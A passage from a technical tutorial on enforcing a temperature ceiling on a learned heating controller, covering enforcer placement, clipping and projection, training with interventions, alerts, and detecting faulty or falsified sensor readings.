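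Other programs may also send setpoints to the thermostat, such as a phone app, an electricity supplier's energy-saving scheme or a schedule left behind by the installer. Ligatti and colleagues list direct access to a device among the situations in which enforcement can fail. Schneider calls the remedy complete mediation, meaning that every relevant action has to pass through the check. In the house, this means that only the enforcer has the thermostat's password. The enforcer can also read the setpoint back at every step and log any value it did not send. It would then detect a stray 31 °C setpoint within five minutes, before the room has warmed noticeably.

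A restart can raise the limit, which the declaration allows only the developer to do. This happens if an occupant has lowered the ceiling to 24 °C and the enforcer reloads the original 26 °C after a power cut. The enforcer therefore has to keep the current ceiling in storage that survives a power cut, and block commands if it cannot read that value. The thermostat may also restart with a factory setting, so the enforcer should check the thermostat's setpoint before relying on it.

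Rules that depend on past setpoints can also fail after a restart that erases the history. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) studies enforcers for limits on speed, acceleration and similar rates of change, and it counts such a limit as satisfied until the history is long enough to evaluate it. Under that definition, the bound on change would permit a jump from 21 to 26 °C just after a restart. The rule that at most 6 of the latest 12 setpoints may exceed 23 °C would never trigger in an enforcer that restarted with an empty list every 25 minutes. Reading the current setpoint from the thermostat fixes the bound on change, but the 12-setpoint rule needs a stored list.

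In the pseudocode, the enforcer is the only route to the thermostat, so if it crashes, the thermostat keeps its last setpoint, which is at most 26 °C. A bypass meant to preserve heating control by forwarding commands directly when the enforcer does not answer would let 31 °C through if the enforcer crashed during fault A. A watchdog, a separate timer that restarts a program when it stops signalling, is a better remedy, but it does not help if the controller keeps repeating the command that caused the crash. The enforcer also logs the commands it passes, so a reader of the log can tell a crash from a night when no command needed correcting.

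### Four places for the check

Suppose that the learned controller runs in a cloud service and sends its commands over the internet to a small computer in the house, which passes them to the thermostat. The developer can put the ceiling in any of four places:

| Place | What the check covers | What can get past it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the learned controller | The controller's own choices | A fault in the controller's program, or a new version without the check |
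| A separate program in the cloud service | Every command the controller issues | Errors on the way to the house, and other programs that write to the thermostat |
| The building's local controller | Every command that arrives through it | A program that writes directly to the thermostat |
| The thermostat's firmware, its built-in software | Every setpoint, whoever sends it | Faults in the thermostat itself |

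A check inside the controller can remove forbidden options before the neural network chooses. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* calls this a pre-shield and contrasts it with a post-shield, which overwrites an unsafe choice afterwards. A pre-shield keeps the controller from selecting 31 °C. However, the check then runs in the same program as the network it restrains, so one fault can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Schneider and Ligatti et al. both require isolation for this reason, meaning that the monitored program must not be able to alter the enforcer's code or data. The pacemaker design goes further and puts the enforcer in separate hardware, which its designers verified with a model checker.

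A separate program in the cloud avoids some of this, but it does not control what happens to a command after it is sent. A program in the house can check the command when it arrives, and it keeps running when the connection fails. Such failures are common enough to matter; the Indiana trial had a week of interruptions.

A check in the firmware is the hardest to bypass, but the manufacturer controls it. The developer may be unable to change its limit, read its log or find out how it treats a value that is not a number. A firmware limit also applies to the occupants, while the declared ceiling applies only to the learned controller. A firmware limit of 26 °C would therefore stop a person from setting the dial to 27 °C, even though doing so would not break the declared ceiling. Even a correct firmware limit does not stop the heater in fault B, because the thermostat itself reads the bad sensor.

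For the example house, the local controller is the best place for the main check because it is the closest point to the thermostat that the developer fully controls. If the thermostat supports its own maximum setpoint and the occupants accept it, that maximum is a useful second layer against programs that bypass the enforcer.

### Google's design of 2018

The cooling system that Gamble and Gao described in August 2018 placed checks both in the cloud and on site. They list eight safety mechanisms:

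- continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints
- automatic failover to a neutral state if the AI system violates them
- smooth transfer during a failover, to prevent sudden changes
- two-layer verification of every action before it takes effect
- constant communication between the cloud and the physical plant
- uncertainty estimation, which removes actions in which the AI system has low confidence
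- rules and heuristics as a backup when the AI system is not in control
- human override at any time

Only the verification and the uncertainty estimation act on a command before it takes effect, and the verification more closely resembles a setpoint ceiling. If different people maintain the constraints in the cloud and in the local control system, a ceiling entered in the wrong unit in one set may still be correct in the other.

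Uncertainty estimation gives weaker protection against a false reading. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* says these estimates are still unreliable and warns that a network can be confident about inputs unlike its training data. The example's controller has learned what to do in a very cold room, so a false cold reading might lead it to command 31 °C with high confidence.

Failover replaces the controller rather than a single command. Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state. In the house, it could be a fixed setpoint of 21 °C. A smooth transfer would matter less there than in a cooling plant, because if the setpoint drops from 26 to 21 °C in one step, the heater turns off and the room still takes about two hours to cool.

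Google also restricted the AI system to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller energy savings. The reported improvement still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, and the company planned to widen the range as the technology matured. With two layers of checks, widening a limit means changing it in both, and the tighter value applies until then.

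## Clipping a setpoint that exceeds the ceiling

When a command of 31 °C reaches the enforcer, the simplest correction is to clip it to the ceiling. For a command u and a ceiling u_max, the enforcer sends

u_safe = min(u, u_max)

With a ceiling of 26 °C, a command of 24 °C stays at 24 °C and a command of 31 °C becomes 26 °C. If the declaration also has a floor, u_min, the formula becomes max(u_min, min(u, u_max)). The example's enforcer drops unreadable values and anything above 35 °C before it applies the formula.

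The clipped setpoint is closer to the command than any other permitted setpoint. If the command u is at or below the ceiling u_max, clipping leaves it unchanged. If u is above the ceiling, every permitted value v satisfies v ≤ u_max < u, so the distance u − v is at least u − u_max, with equality only when v = u_max. For a command of 31 °C and a ceiling of 26 °C, the smallest change that satisfies the rule is therefore 5 °C.

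### Several commands at once

Many houses have a setpoint for each room. If each room has its own ceiling and no rule links the rooms, the enforcer can clip each setpoint separately. This gives the permitted combination nearest to the original, because the squared distance between two combinations is the sum of the squared differences for each room, and clipping makes each difference as small as possible.

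Clipping each command separately can fail when a limit applies to their total. Suppose two electric heaters supplied the house's 8 kW and the controller commanded their power directly. Each heater may use at most 5 kW, and their shared supply can carry at most 8 kW. If the controller commands 7 kW for heater 1 and 4 kW for heater 2, clipping each to its own limit gives 5 kW and 4 kW, which together exceed the supply's limit by 1 kW.

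| Correction | Heater 1 | Heater 2 | Total | Distance from the command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip each heater to 5 kW | 5 kW | 4 kW | 9 kW, forbidden | 2.00 |
| Clip each to 5 kW, then take the remaining excess equally from both | 4.5 kW | 3.5 kW | 8 kW | 2.55 |
| Give each heater a fixed share and clip it to 4 kW | 4 kW | 4 kW | 8 kW | 3.00 |
| Nearest permitted point | 5 kW | 3 kW | 8 kW | 2.24 |

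Clipping to each heater's own limit overloads the supply. Fixed shares of 4 kW protect it, but they change the command more than necessary and would also alter a harmless command of 5 and 2 kW. Finding the nearest permitted point is called projection. Here it means choosing the powers q₁ and q₂ that minimise

(q₁ − 7)² + (q₂ − 4)²

subject to q₁ ≤ 5, q₂ ≤ 5 and q₁ + q₂ ≤ 8. Problems of this form, with a squared distance and linear limits, are called quadratic programs, and standard software solves them quickly when they are small. Clipping is the special case with one command and one limit.

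The nearest point depends on how the developer measures distance. If heater 2 warms a frail person's bedroom, the developer might give its squared change four times the weight, which moves the nearest point to 4.6 and 3.4 kW. If one command is in degrees and another is a fan speed in per cent, the developer must similarly decide how many per cent count as much as one degree.

A permitted set can also consist of separate pieces. Suppose a house may be at exactly 12 °C while the family is away, or anywhere from 18 to 26 °C while they are at home. Projection turns a command of 14.9 °C into 12 °C and a command of 15.1 °C into 18 °C, so a change of 0.2 °C in the command moves the setpoint by 6 °C. Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, built a neural network for such sets. A helper network estimates the distance to each piece, and the method then solves a quadratic program for the piece that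 seems nearest. If the estimate is poor, the method can choose a piece that is farther away, but the output still satisfies the rule. They report 100% safety on double integrators (simple test systems in which the command sets an acceleration) within the sets of states they had verified.

### Replacement and masking

The two main alternatives to projection are replacement and masking. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 published methods by how they change a command. (Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results.) Replacement discards a forbidden command and sends one the developer knows to be safe. Masking removes the forbidden options before the controller chooses.

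| Method | Setpoint when the controller would command 31 °C | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping | 26 °C | The ceiling |
| Replacement with a fixed command | 21 °C, if the developer chose 21 | A command that is safe in every situation |
| Replacement with a random permitted command | Anything from 5 to 26 °C | The whole permitted range |
| Masking | An option at or below 26 °C | Access to the controller's choice |

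Replacing a command that exceeds the ceiling with a fixed one creates a jump at the ceiling. A command of 26.0 °C passes unchanged, but a command of 26.1 °C becomes 21 °C. Replacing it with a random command can be useful during training because it makes the controller try many commands, but in an occupied house it could move the setpoint by 20 degrees from one step to the next.

Masking is easy when the controller chooses from a list of setpoints. Suppose it gives a probability of 60% to 31 °C, 30% to 26 °C and 10% to 24 °C. The mask sets the first probability to zero and scales the others up to 75% and 25%. In fault A, the result would usually be 26 °C, the same as with clipping.

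For a controller that can output any number, Krasowski and colleagues propose compressing the whole range of commands into the permitted range. They require the two ranges to have the same centre. Compressing 5 to 35 °C into 5 to 26 °C doesn't meet that requirement, but it illustrates the effect. A command of 31 °C becomes 23.2 °C, and a permitted command of 21 °C becomes 16.2 °C. An enforcer that compressed the commands of a finished controller would therefore not be transparent. The developer has to train the controller with the compression applied, so that it learns to command 27.9 °C when the room needs 21 °C.

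Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone that moves in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms with ten random starts each. Controllers without a safeguard still broke the limits after training had settled, but those using any of the three methods never did. On the drone task, replacing commands with random permitted ones earned the highest average reward and needed markedly fewer interventions than projection. The researchers advise against projection unless a developer already has a suitable mathematical description of the system.

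Their objections to projection mostly don't apply to a setpoint ceiling. Small numerical errors sometimes left the drone's optimisation problem without a solution, so projection needed a backup, but clipping a single number involves no optimisation. Projection also places the drone's command at the edge of the permitted set, which can leave very few safe commands for the next step. Clipping a setpoint doesn't reduce the safe setpoints available later, because the ceiling stays at 26 °C whatever the controller commanded before.

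The benchmark also measured how well controllers learn and perform, and the safety guarantees assume that the system measures its state to within known error bounds. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence about which method works best when a reading is false.

### The outcome of fault A

Clipping changes the outcome of fault A as follows:

| Time since the fault began | Room without clipping | Room with clipping |
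| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 24.4 °C | 24.4 °C |
| 3.1 hours | 26 °C | 26 °C |
| 5 hours | 28.5 °C | 26 °C |
| 7.5 hours | 31 °C | 26 °C |
| 24 hours | 31 °C | 26 °C |

For the first 3.1 hours, clipping does not change the room's temperature, because the heater runs continuously under either setpoint. If the fault ends after two hours, the room is at 24.4 °C with or without the enforcer, and then takes about an hour and a half to cool back to 21 °C with the heater off.

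After 3.1 hours, the thermostat starts switching the heater off, and the room stays at 26 °C, the lower edge of the 26 to 31 °C range that Health Canada advises avoiding. The rule holds at every step, but the house is still 5 °C warmer than intended. Staying at 26 °C takes an average of 5.2 kW instead of 4.2 kW, about 24% more heat. Without clipping, staying at 31 °C would take 6.2 kW, about 48% more than 4.2 kW. Clipping relies on the thermostat's own sensor to limit the temperature, so in fault B the heater would keep running even with a setpoint of 26 °C.

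Now suppose the 6 °C reading is correct because the family has returned from a winter holiday to a cold house. The controller again commands 31 °C, and the enforcer again sends 26 °C. This time clipping does no harm, because the heater runs at full power under either setpoint and the controller has lowered its command to 24 °C by the time the room reaches 18 °C. The enforcer receives the same command in both cases, so it cannot treat them differently.

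Let u* be the command that the controller would have sent with correct input, and suppose that u* is within the ceiling u_max. Clipping replaces a command u above the ceiling with u_max, the nearest permitted value, which reduces the error from u − u* to u_max − u*. In fault A, the error falls from 10 to 5 degrees. The remaining error is the gap between the ceiling and the right setpoint, so it would be the same for a command of 27 or 35 °C, and it can still be large if the right setpoint is far below the ceiling.

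Clipping never increases the error when the right command is permitted. The same is true of projection onto any convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Projection onto a set with a gap can increase the error. Suppose the permitted setpoints are 12 °C and anything from 18 to 26 °C, the right setpoint is 18 °C, and the controller commands 14 °C. Projection changes the command to 12 °C, the nearest permitted setpoint, which increases the error from 4 to 6 degrees.

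Replacing the setpoint with a fixed 21 °C would keep the room at the temperature the occupants want throughout fault A, but only because they want 21 °C. If they wanted 17 °C for the night, the same replacement would make the room four degrees too warm.

### How clipping hides a fault

In fault A, the thermostat receives 26 °C, which is permitted, so a phone app, an energy report or a monitor that reads setpoints after the enforcer shows no violation. Commands of 27, 31 and 35 °C all arrive as 26 °C, so the thermostat's history doesn't show how far the controller's command exceeded the ceiling. A careful reader might still find it odd that the setpoint has been 26 °C all day, since the controller rarely needs more than 24 °C.

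The milder outcome also makes people less likely to investigate. If a room reached 31 °C, someone would soon look for the cause, but at 26 °C occupants may assume the evening is warm and open a window. The faulty sensor can then stay in service for weeks. Only the enforcer's log shows the original command and the sensor reading that led to it.

With such a record, a developer can calculate the intervention rate, the share of steps at which the enforcer changes the command. In fault A, it is 100%, or 288 interventions a day. In normal use, it should be close to zero. Smaller changes in the rate are harder to interpret. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, a lower intervention rate often went with a higher reward, but this did not always hold in a later experiment.

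In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) trained five controllers to steer a simulated vehicle past ten round obstacles to a goal. An enforcer replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one, using the vehicle's mass and braking force to calculate its stopping distance. The researchers then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration force, and ran each controller for 100 trials at every setting.

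When the enforcer kept its old assumptions, collisions occurred, mainly with weak brakes or a heavy vehicle. Updating the assumptions prevented collisions at every setting. The updated enforcer intervened more often with weak brakes because the vehicle needed more distance to stop. It also intervened more often with a lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration, but the controllers still reached the goal about as often as before or more often. More frequent interventions are a reason to check the system, but they do not by themselves show that the controller has become worse.

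A fixed setpoint ceiling doesn't rely on assumptions about mass or brakes that could become outdated, so a sudden rise in interventions in the house would more likely come from a changed controller, a bad reading or an unusually cold room.

### Controllers that keep learning

Some controllers continue to learn after installation, and clipping complicates this. Suppose that the controller commands 31 °C, the enforcer sends 26 °C, and the room warms. If the training record contains only the controller's command, the learning program credits the result to 31 °C, a setpoint that the thermostat never received. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record such a step:

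| Name | Command in the training record | Reward in the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 31 °C | As received |
| Adaption penalty | 31 °C | Reduced by a penalty for the intervention |
| Safe action | 26 °C | As received |
| Both | One record with 31 °C and one with 26 °C | Reduced for 31 °C, as received for 26 °C |

The safe-action record, which describes what actually happened, improved learning with projection but worsened it with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the worse result to replacement often sending a command that the controller would hardly ever have chosen. This violates the assumption of on-policy algorithms that every recorded command came from the current controller. Off-policy algorithms can learn from commands that came from elsewhere. The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both projection and replacement. Krasowski and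 colleagues recommend it where possible and would use the safe-action record only with off-policy algorithms.

The penalty helps because clipping erases a difference that the controller needs in order to learn. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the problem action aliasing. Commands of 30 and 31 °C both become 26 °C and lead to the same room temperature and the same reward. A learning program that improves its commands in small steps finds no reason to prefer 30 to 31, so it may never move back below the ceiling. A common remedy subtracts

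w · (u − u_safe)²

from the reward, where w is a weight that the developer chooses. With w = 1, a command of 31 °C costs 25 points and one of 30 °C costs 16, so a small step towards the ceiling now improves the result.

Markgraf and colleagues also compared two places for the projection during training. In the first, the learning program treats the enforcer as part of the surroundings and learns its effect from experience. In the second, the projection is the controller's last step, and the program calculates how a change in the raw command affects the command the controller sends. They tested both on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs per setting. Three of the tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, and steering around obstacles. The fourth, which is closest to the thermostat example, was keeping an indoor temperature near its target while spending little on electricity.

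With an algorithm that always gives the same command in the same situation, the simpler arrangement usually did better when neither had a remedy for aliasing. With remedies, at least one version of the built-in arrangement equalled or beat the simpler one on every task, but the built-in versions took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. With an algorithm that chooses its commands partly at random, the two arrangements gave the same results, and the penalty clearly helped on the balancing tasks, helped slightly on the energy task and slightly worsened results on the obstacle task. For a house, a reasonable starting point is to put the enforcer in the surroundings and use a modest penalty.

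In fault A, the penalty has a drawback that these simulations did not cover. The controller's response to a 6 °C reading would be correct if the room really were at 6 °C, but the penalty would train it to command 26 °C instead. The interventions would then stop, although the sensor would still be faulty and the room still 5 °C too warm. The training data would also falsely show a room that stays at 6 °C after hours of heating.

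A developer can avoid this by recording the sensor reading, the controller's command and the executed command at every step, and by keeping steps where the safeguard intervened out of the training data until someone has checked the sensor. If the reading was correct, those steps are valuable for training. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* describes a method that stores the situations in which a safeguard changed a command and replays them to the controller so that it learns faster.

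### An alert on every hit

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) recommends enforcing "action limits" as a basic check on learned programs that take actions in the world, such as bidding on items or marking messages as spam. The limits should be wide enough that normal operation does not reach them. If the system does reach one, an automatic alert should prompt a person to intervene or investigate. The advice comes from experience with working systems, and the paper does not test it in an experiment.

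The ceiling of 26 °C fits this advice because it is two degrees above the controller's ordinary commands. Nobody reads a heating log every evening, so the program has to send a message in addition to the enforcer's log entry "above ceiling".

Sculley and colleagues warn that relying on people to answer alerts can fail when time is short, and they say an automatic response is often worth the investment. In the house, clipping responds automatically by holding the setpoint at 26 °C until somebody reads the message.

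In fault A, the enforcer clips a command every five minutes, and 288 separate messages a day would be easy to ignore. It can send one message for the first clipped command and add later ones to the same alert, which stays open until a person closes it. The message should include what that person needs to tell whether there is a fault, such as "Controller commanded 31 °C, thermostat received 26 °C, temperature reading used by controller 6 °C." Someone in a room at 21 °C can see that the reading is wrong. The family returning from a winter holiday would receive the same message, find that the room really is at 6 °C, and close the alert.

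## Detecting that the input was corrupted

A command above 26 °C usually means that the controller received a false reading, but a house that really is very cold can produce the same command. How strongly a broken ceiling points to a corrupted input depends on how often each of these happens. Suppose that in the example house:

- 1 step in 1,000 has a corrupted input
- 30% of corrupted inputs make the controller command more than 26 °C
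- 1 correct input in 100,000 does the same

A million steps take about nine and a half years. In that time the controller receives 1,000 corrupted inputs, and 300 of them break the ceiling. The 999,000 correct inputs break it about 10 times. The probability that a violation comes from a corrupted input is therefore

300 / (300 + 10) ≈ 97%

The other 700 corrupted inputs (70%) never produce a command above the ceiling. In Fault C, for example, a false reading of 18 °C leads to a permitted setpoint of 24 °C. The absence of a violation at a step is therefore weak evidence that the sensor works. It lowers the probability of a corrupted input at that step from 0.1% to 0.07%.

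The 97% depends heavily on the third assumption. When a family returns to a house at 6 °C, the room takes about 4.3 hours to reach 18 °C. If the controller's command falls linearly from 31 to 24 °C over that range, about 35 commands exceed the ceiling, all based on correct readings. Under the assumption, only about one such command occurs a year. One such return a year would lower the 97% to about 47%. Counting an unbroken run of violations as one event is safer, both for a cold house and for a fault that lasts all day, because the later violations in a run add little evidence.

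To find the remaining 70% of corrupted inputs, a program has to check the readings themselves.

### Checks on the reading alone

The simplest check looks at whether a reading has arrived and how old it is. It detects a dead battery or a broken connection, but it misses every false value that arrives on time, including those in faults A, B and C. It also misses a frozen sensor that keeps sending its last value with a new timestamp.

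A range check is almost as simple. With the range of 10 to 35 °C described earlier, it detects faults A and B but not fault C. It also rejects the correct reading of 6 °C after a winter holiday, so an alarm from this check doesn't prove that the sensor is faulty.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, use both checks in a program that forecasts temperatures in a hotel's cooling system. The program learns from every new reading, so a false one could also damage its later forecasts. It handles missing readings, limits temperatures to a physical range, and limits how far any single reading can change what it has learned. The researchers acknowledge that a bad reading inside the range still disturbs the forecast once. In a replay of hotel records, three sudden spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C disturbed the forecasts for one to nine steps.

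A limit on the rate of change works because a room's temperature changes slowly. With the heater off at 21 °C, the example house loses 4.2 kW, so the room cools by 2.1 °C per hour, or about 0.18 °C per five-minute step. A limit of 0.5 °C per step leaves a margin for colder weather, since at −20 °C outdoors the room would cool by 0.34 °C per step. The reading drops by 15 °C at the start of faults A and B and by 3 °C at the start of fault C, so this check catches all three immediately.

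As with the bound on setpoint changes, the program has to compare each reading with the last one it accepted rather than the last one it received. The room may really have changed since the last accepted reading, so the allowed difference has to grow by 0.5 °C per step, and eventually it is large enough for the false reading to pass again. In fault C, this happens after half an hour, when the allowed difference reaches 3 °C. In fault A, it takes two and a half hours. Once a sensor has failed the check, the program should therefore trust it again only after another source has confirmed its reading.

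Some developers smooth the readings instead of rejecting them. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated building with 20 zones, where a controller increases ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. With ordinary noise, drift and gaps in the data, a controller using raw readings chose a different action in 2.59% of steps from a reference controller that received the true values. Range and jump checks left this almost unchanged at 2.60%. Using the median of the latest three readings raised it to 6.31%, because the median lags behind real changes. In the example house, a median would delay the effect of fault A by only one step: the median of 21, 21 and 6 is 21, but five minutes later the median of 21, 6 and 6 is 6.

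When Saad Saoud made the drift eight times stronger, the controller chose a different action from the reference in 7% of steps, yet air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. The simulated drift varied randomly up and down, so unnecessary and missed ventilation partly cancelled out. Saad Saoud warns that a constant offset could do more harm. The simulation also does not represent any real building.

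The main weakness of the checks so far is that they can miss slow drift. Xu, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that constant offsets and long-term drift cause more than a quarter of the faults in variable air volume terminals, the units that regulate airflow into individual rooms. If the example's sensor drifts down by 0.01 °C per step, one-fiftieth of the rate limit, the drift reaches 3 °C after 25 hours without triggering an alarm.

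### Comparing the reading with something else

A second sensor provides a reading to compare directly with the first. *A Method for Fault Detection and Diagnostics in Ventilation Units* (Mattera, Quevedo and colleagues, 2018) calls duplicate sensors effective but notes that they cost money and take up space. The example house already has a second sensor in its thermostat.

Two working sensors rarely agree exactly. In the Indiana trial, the controller and the thermostat measured temperature in different places, and *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* adds that the thermostat's sensor reported in coarser steps. The alarm threshold has to allow for these differences. With a threshold of 2 °C, the comparison catches faults A and C at once and the drift after about 17 hours. It never catches fault B, because the thermostat reads the same bad sensor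 and the two values agree. The comparison also can't show which sensor is wrong when the two disagree.

A physical prediction can catch fault B without another temperature sensor. The program needs to know how long the heater ran during the last step, from which it calculates the average heat output q in kW. With the outdoor temperature at 0 °C, the heat equation then gives

predicted reading = last reading + (q − 0.2 · last reading) / 24

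The 24 is the house's heat capacity of 2 kWh per °C multiplied by 12 steps per hour. In fault B, the heater runs at full power, so a room at 6 °C should warm by 0.28 °C per step, but the reading stays at 6 °C.

The prediction also catches fault C if the program starts after the fault and never receives the earlier reading of 21 °C. While the heater runs, a room at 18 °C should warm by 0.18 °C per step. Once the real room has settled at 24 °C, the heater averages 4.8 kW. A room at 18 °C loses only 3.6 kW, so if the reading were correct, it would still be rising by 0.05 °C per step on average.

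In three months of hotel data, forecasts by Ali and colleagues differed from the next reading by an average of 0.11 °C for fan-coil units, which heat or cool single rooms, and by 0.37 to 0.39 °C for larger air-handling equipment. Triggering an alarm whenever the difference exceeds 0.1 °C would therefore cause constant alarms. A program that keeps learning from the sensor it checks may also come to treat a slow drift in its readings as normal.

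### How the control loop hides a faulty sensor

In fault C, the reading stays at 18 °C whatever the room temperature, but the reading from a sensor with a constant offset still rises when the room warms. If the sensor reads 3 °C too low, and the controller raises its command by one degree for every degree the reading falls from 21 to 18 °C, the low reading leads to more heat, which raises the reading. The system settles with the room at 22.5 °C and the reading at 19.5 °C. The reading is only 1.5 °C below normal, despite the 3 °C error, because the room is 1.5 °C warmer than normal.

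Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, studied this effect in a public simulated dataset covering a full year of an air-handling unit's operation. In the runs where the supply-air sensor had an offset, the control system adjusted the cooling until the sensor's readings looked nearly normal again. The correlation between the supply-air and mixed-air temperatures changed much more, from −0.33 without a fault to +0.96 with an offset of −4 °C.

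In one study, a model trained only on fault-free data predicted each temperature from the other sensors. A program averaged the prediction errors over each day and flagged the day if any sensor's average was more than three standard deviations above normal. It flagged 83% of days with an offset of +2 °C, at least 98% of days with offsets of −2, +4 or −4 °C, and no fault-free days. A simple physical equation for mixing air did no better than chance because it did not include the faulty sensor, and a prediction check has to include the sensor it is meant to test.

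The method needed a whole day for each decision. Chahine and Noura tested constant offsets but not drift. With the smaller offsets, a neighbouring sensor often showed the largest error, so the program was more reliable at detecting a fault than at identifying which sensor was faulty. Their data had none of the noise and gaps found in real buildings.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The most resource-intensive check measures how much an input differs from the controller's training data. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) justify such a check in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* by noting that neural networks can behave unreliably on unfamiliar inputs, such as camera images of a runway in rain when the training images all showed clear weather.

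A false reading can still resemble the training data. The example's controller was trained on very cold rooms, so 6 °C is within its training range, and 18 °C is ordinary on a winter morning. Only the sequence is strange, because no room cools from 21 to 6 °C in five minutes. A check for unfamiliar inputs therefore has to examine several readings together, along with what the heater was doing.

Chahine and Noura also tested a method of this kind, principal component analysis, which learns how a system's measurements usually vary together and scores how badly new data fit that pattern. They measured how well the scores separated faulty from normal days, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For false room temperatures in a fan-coil unit, principal component analysis reached between 0.63 and 0.90, while predicting each sensor separately reached 1. A single overall score spreads a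 local fault across all the measurements. On the air-handling unit, both methods were almost perfect.

### Adding up small disagreements

A drift produces disagreements that are too small for a single-step limit but always point in the same direction. A cumulative-sum test adds them up. Let x(k) be the predicted reading minus the actual reading at step k. The program calculates

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + x(k) − 0.005)

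and raises an alarm when S exceeds 0.5 °C. The 0.005 is an allowance for small errors. It makes the sum shrink when the predictions are good, and the maximum keeps the sum from going below zero. This version finds readings that are too low, which make the house too warm. A second sum with the sign of x reversed finds readings that are too high.

With the drifting sensor, the disagreement x is 0.01 °C at the first step. It then grows slowly because the program calculates the heat loss from a reading that is too low. The sum passes 0.5 °C at step 66, after five and a half hours, when the reading is 0.66 °C too low but x is still only about 0.015 °C.

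The following table shows when each check first raises an alarm, assuming a correct heat equation and no measurement noise. The drift stops at 3 °C.

| Alarm when | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C | Drift of 0.01 °C per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reading is missing or over 10 minutes old | never | never | never | never |
| The reading is outside 10 to 35 °C | at once | at once | never | never |
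| The reading changes by more than 0.5 °C in a step | at once | at once | at once | never |
| The reading differs from the thermostat's by more than 2 °C | at once | never | at once | after about 17 hours |
| The reading differs from the prediction by more than 0.5 °C | at once | at once | at once | never |
| The cumulative sum exceeds 0.5 °C | at once | at once | at once | after 5.5 hours |

The cumulative sum looks best in the table because the example's heat equation is exact. If the developer underestimates the heat loss by 10%, a working sensor at 21 °C produces a disagreement of 0.0175 °C per step, which is more than the drift produces at first, and the alarm goes off falsely after about three and a half hours. An allowance of 0.02 °C would absorb that error, but in a house with an exact model it would delay the drift alarm to about 19 hours, when the reading is 2.3 °C too low. Two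 estimates of the Indiana house's heat loss, made by different methods, differed by nearly a factor of two, so choosing a useful allowance for a real house may take weeks of records.

### False alarms

The heat equation doesn't include the effect of opening a window. Suppose an open window doubles the heat loss to 0.4 kW per °C. With the heater at full power, the program predicts that the room will warm by 0.16 °C per step, but the room cools very slightly. The difference of about 0.175 °C per step pushes the cumulative sum over its threshold after 15 minutes. A sensor stuck at 18 °C, as in fault C, produces almost the same difference, 0.18 °C per step.

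The thermostat's sensor can distinguish an open window from fault C. Both sensors read a little under 21 °C when the window is open, but they differ by at least 3 °C in fault C. If the system acted only when both alarms went off, it would avoid most false alarms from open windows but miss fault B, in which the sensors agree.

Another option is to raise the threshold to 2 °C. A window could then stay open for 55 minutes instead of 10 without setting off the alarm, but the cumulative sum would detect the drift only after 14 hours, when the reading is about 1.7 °C too low. Short airings can also add up. Ten minutes with the window open raises the sum to 0.34 °C, and the sum then falls by only 0.005 °C per step. With the original threshold of 0.5 °C, a second airing on the same morning would set off the alarm.

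An open window can also trigger the rate check if the sensor hangs beside it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that a sensor has a time constant, as the house does. If the air around the sensor suddenly becomes 2 °C colder and the time constant is five minutes, the reading drops by about 1.3 °C in one step, well over the 0.5 °C limit. The sensor is correctly measuring the air beside the window, which is colder than the rest of the room.

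How much a window affects indoor temperature depends on the weather. *Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025), which proposes a thermal model as a benchmark for finding faults, notes that a broken window causes no detectable change when the indoor and outdoor temperatures are equal. A threshold that causes no false alarms in May could therefore cause many in January.

Because corrupted inputs are rare, many of the alarms from even a good check are false. Suppose a check catches every corrupted input and wrongly flags 1 correct input in 1,000. In a million steps, 1,000 of them with corrupted inputs, it raises 1,000 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about half its alarms are right. A false alarm occurs every three and a half days on average. An alarm from this check is much weaker evidence than a broken ceiling, which is right 97% of the time under the original assumptions.

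*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses a cumulative-sum detector in a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart. The detector had a false-alarm rate of just under 5% on clean data, and the control method assumed that it would miss 30% of attacks. A false-alarm rate of 5% per step would mean about 14 false alarms a day in the example house.

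### Deliberately false readings

Attackers can send false readings that look more ordinary than those of a broken sensor. Manzella and Hastings (2026), in *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models*, tested how well five programs detect such data in a simulated building network that uses BACnet, a common communication standard for building equipment. They trained each program to recognize normal messages, then tested it on six kinds of attack.

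The researchers scored the detectors with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack messages found. The best detectors scored 0.99 on attacks that flood the network with messages. On false sensor data, the best scores were 0.77 when a value changed suddenly and 0.73 when the false values repeated earlier normal ones. False data requires few messages, and each one resembles legitimate traffic.

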